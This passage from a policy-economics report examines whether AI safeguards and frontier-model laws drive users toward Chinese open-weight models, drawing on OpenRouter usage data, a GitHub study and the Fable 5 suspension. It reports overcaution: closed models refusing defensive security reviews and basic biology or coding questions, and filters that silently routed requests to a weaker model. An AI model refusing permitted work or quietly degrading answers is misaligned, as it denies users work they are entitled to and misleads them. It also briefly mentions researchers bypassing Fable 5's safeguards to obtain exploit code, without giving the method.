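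Companies also delay releases when no law requires it. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public from April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version for general use. A safety rule requiring similar precautions would have added little delay in this case, because the company had already decided to wait.

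### Refusals of legitimate work

The clearest examples of users turning to Chinese models because of safeguards come from software security, where defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website. Its security team first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the safeguards blocked the work. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the team then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The Stack reports that the team ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 logs of the attackers' activity.

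In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the education company Coursera, describes a similar problem. Ng asked AI agents to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source program that Ng's team had written. Claude Fable 5 refused, with an offer to continue on a less capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks but refused to go further. The team finished the review with GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ng says a number of security officers have complained of similar refusals.

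Both accounts come from people with an interest in open models, since Hugging Face distributes them and Ng was promoting a program that runs them. But they describe specific events in which the reason for switching is unusually clear. The users wanted a closed American model, met a refusal and then chose a Chinese open-weight one. Neither account says the users gave up closed models for other work. Both teams were trying to protect a system, so their switch probably did no harm. The risk would come from people with worse intentions making the same switch.

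SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited the case to argue that American models should not face limits on tasks that Chinese models perform anyway. His argument makes sense for routine work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the model's safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. When the company examined a reported way around those safeguards, it found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Sacks's argument is much weaker for abilities that only the strongest models have, because a user who is refused cannot yet get the same help elsewhere.

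Constantin reports that, besides security requests, Fable 5's filters flagged requests about biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of frontier models, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it did this to requests about frontier model development. AI researchers objected that the company was secretly giving them worse answers, and Anthropic changed the practice within days. Biologists could have the same reasons to switch as security teams, but all the cases of switching described here involve security.

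Average refusal rates can understate this problem. Anthropic's original weapons filters raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The redesigned system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, or one in 2,000, during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most people would never notice, but a specialist whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones could get refusals every day. The 0.05 percent figure also covers only weapons filters, and Fable 5's cybersecurity filters may well refuse more harmless requests.

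Usage limits could also push people away, but companies often impose them because they are short of computing capacity, and a user who leaves over such a limit is not responding to regulation. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter came mainly from computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts.

### Safeguards that laws require and safeguards that companies choose

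Whether these refusals count against regulation depends on why the safeguards exist. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 requires developers to write policies and report on risks. The law does not specify which requests to refuse. Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters itself, and repealing SB 53 would not have made the model carry out Ng's security review.

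The distinction is less sharp in practice. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so a safeguard the company chose can become binding until it revises the framework. The EU goes further for models with systemic risk by requiring providers to reduce the risks they find. Providers can choose the method, but a cautious company may decide that refusing more requests is the easiest way to show compliance.

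Companies may also add safeguards to make regulation less likely. Luta Security, a cybersecurity firm, complains of "self-imposed guardrails" that American developers feel pressed to adopt so that the government does not single them out for export controls. If that is right, the threat of regulation caused some model refusals that no law required. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since a company might install the same filter out of concern about misuse.

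Developers can also reduce the problem by checking who the user is. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations while keeping it from the public. A rule that allowed such exceptions would drive away fewer defenders than one requiring the same refusals for everyone, though small firms and independent researchers might struggle to qualify.

### Withdrawal from a market

A company will leave a market if it expects staying to cost more than it earns there. Paperwork is unlikely to cost a leading developer that much, but large penalties could. The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3 percent of global annual revenue, would be about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion.

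However, companies can easily threaten to leave a market without doing so. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice.

Governments can also cut off access directly. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and nearly 150 security leaders then signed a letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Such an order affects users far more abruptly than a duty to publish a safety plan.

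### What stricter rules might cost

Leading developers have treated the existing transparency duties as tolerable. Anthropic supported SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "light-touch approach". In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the duties in California's, New York's and Illinois's laws and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI has its own interest in the proposal, since it would gain a single national standard, but it would hardly propose making these duties national if it found them crippling. *SB 53 FAQs*, which defends an earlier version of the bill, argues that the companies it covers can easily afford to comply.

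Some sceptics of heavier regulation accept mandatory transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Among industry groups, however, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that some of these groups might not have had time to reconsider after late changes to the text.

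Critics have a stronger case on liability. SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models, but the investors who fought SB 1047 feared such liability. Its cost, like that of monitoring and unlike that of paperwork, grows with use, because each additional user adds some chance of a lawsuit. A developer can respond by buying insurance, charging more or refusing more requests, and users would notice at least the last two. Ball instead proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorised by the government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The proposal depends on developers accepting close supervision in return for that protection, which suggests that Ball expects liability to worry them more than audits do.

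Requiring approval before release could also cost a developer far more than paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would have raised that by 10 percent, a month's wait would cost it about $570 million in revenue, more than 28 times the annual compliance bill in the worked example. Users would also have to wait, but they could keep using the company's previous model. They would have a reason to switch only if an alternative overtook that model before regulators approved the new one, so a review lasting a few weeks would be much less likely to drive them away than one lasting a year.

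## How readily users change models, and why open-weight use has grown

Users who dislike how a rule has changed a model may keep using it anyway, because switching takes work. Some software developers can switch in seconds, but a company with approved suppliers usually has far more to do. Researchers also know less about how such companies choose models.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model processes. The leading American companies' closed models lost most of their share of use on OpenRouter in the first half of 2026. Lower prices and better alternatives explain this shift more convincingly than regulation does.

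### What a switch involves

A developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one string of text in a program, but Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that developers take weeks to respond when a better rival appears. Across 358 model versions followed from February 2024 to October 2026, a model's share of use takes about five and a half weeks to move halfway to its new level after a better rival appears. Developers need this time to test the new model on their own tasks and adapt their software to it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu reason that heavy users move first because they recover the cost of this work sooner.

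Switching models is more work for a company that has built one into its daily operations. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists the obstacles: connections to other software, access permissions, and prompts and tests that staff have tuned to one model. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies also need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable. Downloaded weights come with neither, but a hosting company can provide both, so a company that would never sign a contract with DeepSeek might still use DeepSeek's model through an American cloud provider.

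A person with a chat subscription can switch by opening a rival's app. They mainly lose their past conversations and whatever the service has learned about their preferences, since neither transfers easily. Many subscribers change models without deciding to, because chat services usually move everyone to a new default model when they release one. If one service refuses a question, subscribers can also ask another and keep paying for the first. Economists call using several providers multi-homing.

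Sometimes a provider cannot take on users who want to switch to its model. Taboga notes that Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to subscribe.

### Most use stayed with closed models in 2025

Three releases in early 2025 gave an early indication of how users switch between models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) compared daily use on OpenRouter before and after the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three gained users quickly. As use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, use of its predecessor fell, but use of DeepSeek's models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama showed no obvious change. Use of the two Gemini models rose without a visible fall in use of any comparable model. Fradkin concludes that some releases mainly replace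 an older model, while others expand the market.

These are comparisons of trends around a date, so another event, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could have affected them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free at first, with usage limits.

Zhang and colleagues studied a longer record than Fradkin and found that when a leading model version loses share in its first year, newer versions from other companies take about four fifths of the loss. The developer's own newer versions take between a tenth and a third. The two studies seem to conflict, but both can be right because Fradkin looked at amounts of use and Zhang and colleagues looked at shares. A new model that attracts entirely new use reduces every other model's share without taking customers from any of them.

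Fradkin also noticed that price and test scores did not fully explain which model people used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, yet developers used it less. Fradkin could not tell whether Claude was better in ways the test did not measure, or whether people kept using it because of habit, branding or integration with coding tools.

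*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found the same puzzle across all of OpenRouter. On average, closed models processed 80 percent of tokens and received more than 95 percent of spending, although they cost about six times as much as open-weight models. Taboga cites average prices from this research of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones from May to September 2025, which would make the ratio about eight. Closed models' performance advantage was much smaller than the price difference, at around 10 percent on common tests, and open-weight models typically caught up with a given closed model within three to six months.

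Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which users chose a closed model although a cheaper open-weight model scored higher. Moving all of that use to the better-scoring model would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent. They estimate that the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. This is a large extrapolation, because OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market. The estimate also leaves out differences between models that tests don't measure, such as reliability. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they cannot separate switching costs from brand loyalty, lack of information or reluctance to use foreign models.

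Most use stayed with closed models in mid-2025 even though they cost six times as much as open-weight models. A rule that raised closed models' prices by a few percent probably would not have driven those users away.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, examined records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and from OpenRouter. The share of firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent two years later. Most of these firms still gave more than 90 percent of their use to a single model, so they were probably experimenting with the others. Experimenting can still make a later switch easier, because the firm has already arranged access and learned how the second model behaves.

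OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z published a larger study at the end of the year, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use. Both organisations have an interest in a market with many competing models, and one author, Anjney Midha, had argued against SB 1047. Open-weight models reached about a third of use by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2 percent of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks, and averaged 13 percent over the year. Open-weight models from other countries averaged slightly more.

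The study also followed groups of users who started with a model in the same month. Among the most loyal groups, which had started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40 percent were still using the model five months later. Groups that started later left faster. OpenRouter's customers therefore changed models often, even while closed models as a group kept most of the use.

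### How strongly use responds to price

The price elasticity of use is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. Published estimates for AI models range from nearly zero to about 2, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate of how strongly use responds to price comes from the OpenRouter and a16z study. When Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against its price, a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They conclude that demand responds weakly to price. The plot can't establish this, because better models tend to cost more. Quality can keep an expensive model popular, which hides the effect of price when models are compared with each other. The same model might still lose many users if its price doubled.

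Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different hosts of the same model. The model's quality stays the same when one host's price changes from day to day relative to the others. They estimate an elasticity just above 1. This figure may overstate how readily users would leave a model, since a customer who leaves an expensive host can buy the same model from a cheaper one.

Zhang and colleagues compare model versions after allowing for capability, speed and other features. Their basic estimate is 0.69, which they think is probably too low because expensive versions may have advantages missing from the data. They get 0.87 from responses to changes in a version's own list price, 1.4 to 1.9 from companies' profit margins (assuming companies set prices to maximise profit), and up to about 2 from another method.

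These figures allow a rough test of the burdens worked out earlier. In the type of demand model that Zhang and colleagues use, if a rule multiplies the price of every covered model by *f*, the ratio of covered to uncovered use changes as follows:

new ratio = old ratio × *f*^(−*λ*)

Here *λ* is the price coefficient, between 0.69 and 2. Suppose covered models start with half of all use, so the old ratio is 1.

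| Burden | Price increase | Covered share if *λ* = 0.69 | Covered share if *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork for a company of Anthropic's size | 0.03% | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| Anthropic's redesigned weapons filters | 0.5% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Anthropic's first weapons filters | 11.9% | 48.1% | 44.4% |

Paperwork would cause almost no users to switch at either value, but expensive monitoring could shift up to 5.6 percentage points of use in this example. These shifts would take months. The estimates are probably too high for the market as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily. The calculation covers only price, so it excludes users who switch because a model refuses their request.

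### The fall in closed models' share in 2026

The market had not settled with open-weight models at roughly 30 percent, contrary to what Aubakirova and colleagues thought. Taboga estimated weekly use on OpenRouter at three dates, counting the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI separately. The amounts are in trillions of tokens, and the column for all other models is the total minus those four companies' closed models.

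| Week beginning | All models | Four US companies' closed models | All other models | Four companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four companies' share barely changed between the first two dates, even though DeepSeek released R1 at the start of that year. It then fell by 39 percentage points in six months, but use of their closed models still grew nearly fortyfold over the full eighteen months.

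The four companies' share fell from 64 percent to 23 percent even though use of their models grew about 39-fold, because use of all other models grew more than 230-fold. Total use grew about 109-fold.

These totals would result if closed models' customers all stayed while new customers and new tasks went elsewhere, or if many customers left while the remaining ones used far more. Zhang and colleagues also tracked 277 applications on OpenRouter and found that leading model versions lost share mainly because applications replaced them with newer ones, and hardly at all because the applications that relied on them shrank. A new leading version typically entered an application's ten most-used models within a week or so. Existing customers clearly switch, though many of these replacements were from one closed model to another.

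The "all other models" group includes closed models from smaller companies as well as American open-weight models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Open-weight models probably account for most of the group's growth, because a separate snapshot in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts them at 69.1 percent of OpenRouter tokens from models classified as open or closed. The last week of Taboga's data is unusual because it began four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and followed the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June.

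Token counts exaggerate the commercial importance of cheap models. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as the others, their 23 percent of tokens would account for about 64 percent of spending. Some models also use more tokens for the same work. According to Taboga, Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on one standard set of tests, while the median model produced about 63 million. Moving a task from a typical model to Kimi K3 could therefore double the token count.

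### Measures from outside OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch. Other sources cover different users, and each has its own gaps.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens that each model processes on one marketplace | Large firms with negotiated contracts, companies' own chat apps, models that people run themselves |
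| Microsoft Azure, July 2023 to June 2025 | Tokens by firm and model | Anthropic's and Google's models, and customers of other clouds |
| Ramp's spending data | Payments by businesses that manage their spending through Ramp | Other businesses, free use, and often the model behind a host's bill |
| Hugging Face downloads | Copies of open-weight models | Closed models, and what people do with a copy |
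| Surveys of companies | What managers report | Use that managers don't know about or prefer not to disclose |
| Consumer app figures | People who use a chat app | Developers, and models inside other companies' products |

Azure processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025 alone, an amount OpenRouter took most of the year to reach. Azure's customers also probably include more large, established companies than OpenRouter's. Even so, Demirer and colleagues found that most use on both platforms went to models well below the most capable available. Many tasks evidently don't need a frontier model, so an open-weight model that trails the frontier can still replace a closed one. However, the Azure data end before the big changes of 2026.

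Downloads are the best-known sign of Chinese models' popularity but a poor measure of use. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a host with thousands of customers, and an automated system may download the same model many times. Downloads do reflect some use that OpenRouter misses because, as Aubakirova and colleagues point out, people often run small models on their own computers.

Surveys may understate the use of Chinese models. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many companies avoid publicising their use because it is politically sensitive. NPR also quotes Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, who sees many companies' AI spending. Kharazian says the use of Chinese models is growing because businesses want something that American companies don't yet offer. Kharazian expects American companies to respond with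 competitive prices or good open-weight models of their own.

None of these other measures confirms that closed models lost share across the whole market as sharply as they did on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly. The OpenRouter figures are best read as describing the customers who can switch most easily.

### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that manages email and calendars. At first it relied heavily on Anthropic's best models. Flo Crivello, its chief executive, told NPR that Anthropic had become the company's largest expense, "more than payroll". In June 2026 Crivello announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek's V4 model, which was "just 10x cheaper" and had saved the company millions of dollars.

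In Lindy's own engineering account, *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc (2026) explains that the company's pricing works only if the cost of running models keeps falling. Lindy moved most of its traffic, including work that had gone to Google's Gemini, to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet remained available for harder tasks and for users who selected it. Costs fell by about 90 percent on the traffic that moved, which matches Crivello's figure.

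Škvorc says that changing the model's name in the software was easy, and that the real work was proving users would still trust the assistant. The process went roughly as follows.

1. Engineers replayed real tasks through several candidates, including Chinese models from Zhipu and Moonshot, and compared the results.
2. They tested the same model on different hosts and found that its scores varied. Their best guess was that some hosts ran compressed versions or had faulty software.
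3. They rewrote prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched those of the old setup.
4. They gave the new model to a small percentage of users, including their own employees, and increased the share gradually.
5. They watched live test results and whether people kept using the product, which took at least a few weeks to show.

An earlier attempt with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had failed at the fourth step. The model did well when engineers replayed old tasks, but one user complained that the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. Benchmark scores would not have shown this problem, which may help explain why so many of the users Nagle and Yue studied stayed with models that looked like poor value.

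Lindy moved most of its work from a closed American model to a Chinese open-weight one on a host that the state laws don't cover, which is the shift that opponents of strict rules predict. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions* describes the host, Atlas Cloud, as an American company running the model on American soil, so Lindy did not send its customers' emails to a company in China.

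Lindy switched because of price, though, and a rule that raised the price slightly would have made little difference to its decision. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a closed model and could save 90 percent by switching. The switch is worth $900,000 a year, minus the cost of the engineering work. If a rule raised the closed model's price by 0.03 percent, as in the earlier estimate for paperwork, the switch would be worth another $300 a year, which would sway only a company that was almost exactly undecided. A rule that made Lindy's assistant refuse ordinary requests could matter far more, because customers would notice.

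The move may not be permanent. The Decoder reports that Crivello said Lindy would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices. Lindy has already built the tests and the gradual rollout, so switching back would presumably take less effort than the first switch.

Lindy is one of several such companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting with Chinese models in their daily operations. Other firms have decided against it. Jon Gordner, who runs the startup Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth using if his team then spent two or three weeks fixing its mistakes.

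### What drove the growth

Companies most often cite price as their reason for using open-weight models, but the price difference alone can't explain why use grew when it did. Open-weight models already cost about a sixth as much as closed models in mid-2025, when closed models still processed 80 percent of tokens, so something else must have changed by the following summer.

One change was that users' bills grew. Early chatbots answered short questions, but coding agents read large amounts of text and call a model many times to finish one task. Programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year, and programming requests often had over 20,000 input tokens. A sixfold price difference matters far more to a company whose model bill exceeds its payroll than to one that spends $500 a month on models. NPR quotes Uber's chief executive,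 Dara Khosrowshahi, as saying the company had used up its annual AI budget in a quarter.

Coding also made switching more worthwhile because, as Zhang and colleagues found, capability affects the choice of model more in programming than in any other kind of work. A leading version's share halves in about nine weeks in programming, compared with about seven months in role-play, where people use a model to act out characters and stories.

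The alternatives also improved. Aubakirova and colleagues observed that use of open-weight models jumped when companies released strong ones, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed higher afterwards, so brief curiosity is unlikely to explain the increase. Demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's capacity although the model was not especially cheap, which suggests that quality matters apart from price. Running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and more than three times as much as on Zhipu's GLM 5.2. According to Fortune, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang gave both reasons for using a Moonshot model, calling it "better quality" at a "cheaper cost".

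The effects of price and new releases on which model people use are hard to separate. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so lower prices mostly come with new models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability still falls by about 70 percent a year, as new models offer the same ability for less. A developer who moves to a new open-weight model is often responding to both the lower price and the new release.

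Free offers have affected the figures in both directions. In late 2025 xAI made a model free through some consumer applications, which brought many new users to a closed American model. Subscription discounts have a similar effect. Gordner believes that Anthropic and OpenAI subsidise their monthly plans, and told NPR that Comment.io would start evaluating Chinese and open-source models if those discounts ended. Some users may therefore stay with closed models only as long as the companies can afford the discounts.

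Control over data explains how American companies use Chinese models better than it explains why they leave American ones. Many choose a host that keeps their data in the United States, but Anthropic or OpenAI could also have kept it there. Zhang and colleagues tested whether developers favour open weights after allowing for price, capability and the company behind the model. One method gave a positive effect and another a negative one, but neither estimate clearly differed from zero. The test provides little evidence about organisations that run models on their own machines, for whom control may matter much more.

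Looser safeguards probably attracted some users to open-weight models. Role-play made up more than half of all open-weight use on OpenRouter in 2025. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70 percent in May to about 42 percent late in the year, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models appeal to these users partly because they have fewer content filters. The study had no access to the conversations and did not ask users why they switched, so this explanation is a plausible guess. If it is right, filters can lead ordinary users to switch models, as well as the security teams that American models refused to help. But a rule against helping with weapons or cyberattacks would not require companies to block romantic fiction.

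The timing does not rule out regulation as a cause. Open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter use before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but nearly all of the decline in Taboga's figures came afterwards. The EU's duties on AI developers were also in force during that decline, though the Commission could not yet impose fines.

SB 53 is unlikely to have caused so large a shift, since it barely affects prices or refusals. Crivello and Škvorc both attribute Lindy's move to cost, and the other companies in NPR's report cite price and quality. The growth of open-weight use does weaken one defence of strict rules, that users are too attached to leading closed models to leave. Many developers on OpenRouter can leave within weeks if they have a good enough reason, but the evidence so far does not show that existing frontier laws have led them to do so.

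## What users did when access to a leading service was cut off

Usage trends cannot show why people changed models, because prices, quality and rules were all changing at once. A sudden loss of access is easier to study because it has a known date and cause. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its best public model for 19 days. The users a researcher could trace mostly switched to an older Anthropic model. Use of a new Chinese open-weight model also rose sharply, but it came out only days after the order, so its growth may have had little to do with the suspension.

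### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that do defensive security work. On June 12, the company received an export-control directive covering both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

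Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. By several accounts, the directive was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later said the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

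The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

Fable 5 came back on July 1 with new restrictions. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they would have to buy credits for it. Anthropic later moved that date to July 12, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*,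 an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and more of their coding tasks.

From June 12 to July 1, users could not use the model at all. For the next week or two they could use it, but with more refusals and a usage cap, which is closer to the effect a strict safety rule might have.

### Where Fable 5's users went

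*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to test whether a model with better test scores helps programmers finish more work, and also recorded which models programmers used. It followed people on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Programmers there propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, which the project can accept ("merge") or turn down. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line that credits the model, and Hua collected public pull requests containing such a line.

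Hua tracked 297 developers who named Fable 5 in at least one pull request during its first three days. The percentages below refer to their pull requests with a Claude credit line.

| Period | Fable 5's status | Pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Available | 82.3% |
| June 15 to 30 | Suspended | 0.9% |
| July 2 to 15 | Available again, with new limits | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6 percent of these pull requests named Opus 4.8. Developers could select it in the tool they already used, without a new account or contract.

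They seem to have lost little by moving, although Opus 4.8 scored 10.8 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. The developers opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day, including those without a Claude label, before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so it may have made no difference.

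Merging is a weak test of quality, because developers merged their own work in 95 percent of the pull requests that Hua checked. Fable 5 may have saved time or written better code in ways that this measure misses. Still, a developer who can work as usual with the second-best model has little reason to look for a less-tested one. Hua suggests that the older model could already do the tasks people give to coding agents.

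Fable 5's share after its return was low partly because of how one developer labelled their work, so it does not necessarily show lasting damage to the model. In July, 33.7 percent of the group's Claude-labelled pull requests did not name a model, mostly because of that developer's custom footer. Among those that did, Fable 5's share was about 41 percent (26.9 ÷ 66.3). The usage cap, the July 4 holiday and the release of Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 probably also lowered its share.

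Price may have mattered too. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in roughly the first month after its return. Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp concluded that most businesses did not think the extra performance was worth the money. Many customers might have gone back to cheaper Claude models even without the government's intervention.

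### Work that the GitHub labels miss

Hua selected pull requests by their Claude label, so the percentages cannot show whether anyone left Claude. A developer who used Z.ai's GLM or an OpenAI model during the suspension would have produced fewer labelled pull requests.

Of the 253 developers who opened a pull request during the suspension, 84 opened one with a line crediting Claude. The other 169 may have used a competitor's model, used Claude without crediting it, or written the code themselves. Across the whole group, the share of pull requests crediting Claude fell from 16.5 percent in the three release days to 6.7 percent during the suspension.

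The finding about Opus 4.8 therefore describes a small part of these developers' work:

74.6% × 6.7% ≈ 5% of all their pull requests

Two details make a mass departure less likely. The labelled share had also been 6.7 percent before Fable 5 came out, so the suspension returned it to its usual level, not below it. The share was unusually high on the three release days, perhaps because people were trying a new model and wanted to say so. Claude's work also often goes unlabelled. Hua checked 1,219 merged pull requests whose underlying code changes named a Claude model, and only 1 percent also named the model in the description. About 22 percent had no Claude line of any kind.

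But the developers in the study had tried a new Claude model within three days and credited it in public, which suggests that they liked Anthropic's products more than most programmers do. The study also leaves out private code, where most companies do their work. It is good evidence that many people found an older model from the same company an acceptable replacement, but it reveals almost nothing about how many switched to another company's models.

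### GLM's rise on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures cover many companies' models, so unlike Hua's labels, they can show moves between companies. The most detailed account of that month is *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post that compiles weekly shares from OpenRouter's data.

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
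| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The post concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, but its weekly shares overstate GLM's gain, apparently because they count only the new version, GLM-5.2. The post's own daily figures show an older version, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which is 0.44 trillion of the weekly total of 24 trillion, or 1.8 percent. With both versions included, GLM had about 2.3 trillion of 32 trillion tokens in the last week, or 7.2 percent. Its share therefore rose by about 5.4 percentage points over the month, not 6.7.

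The shares of the eight companies in the full table also add up to almost exactly 100 percent in the first two weeks, although OpenRouter carries models from many others. The author probably left smaller companies out of the total, at least in those weeks. The table is good enough to show a large change, but differences of a percentage point or less may not be real.

Anthropic's decline looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5's release, since its 20.7 percent share in the second week included use driven by excitement about the launch. Its share was 19.1 percent before the launch and 1.5 points lower by the end of the month. Total use of OpenRouter was growing quickly, and Anthropic's tokens rose 23 percent, from about 4.6 trillion in the first week to 5.6 trillion in the last, even though Fable 5 was no longer available.

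The launch of GLM-5.2 overlapped almost completely with the suspension. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reports that Z.ai gave the model to subscribers of its coding plan on June 13, the day after the directive. OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026) dates the release of the model's API, which lets other software use it, to June 16. The model would have attracted users even without the suspension, because it was a strong coding tool, cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5 and had a licence that let anyone use it freely.

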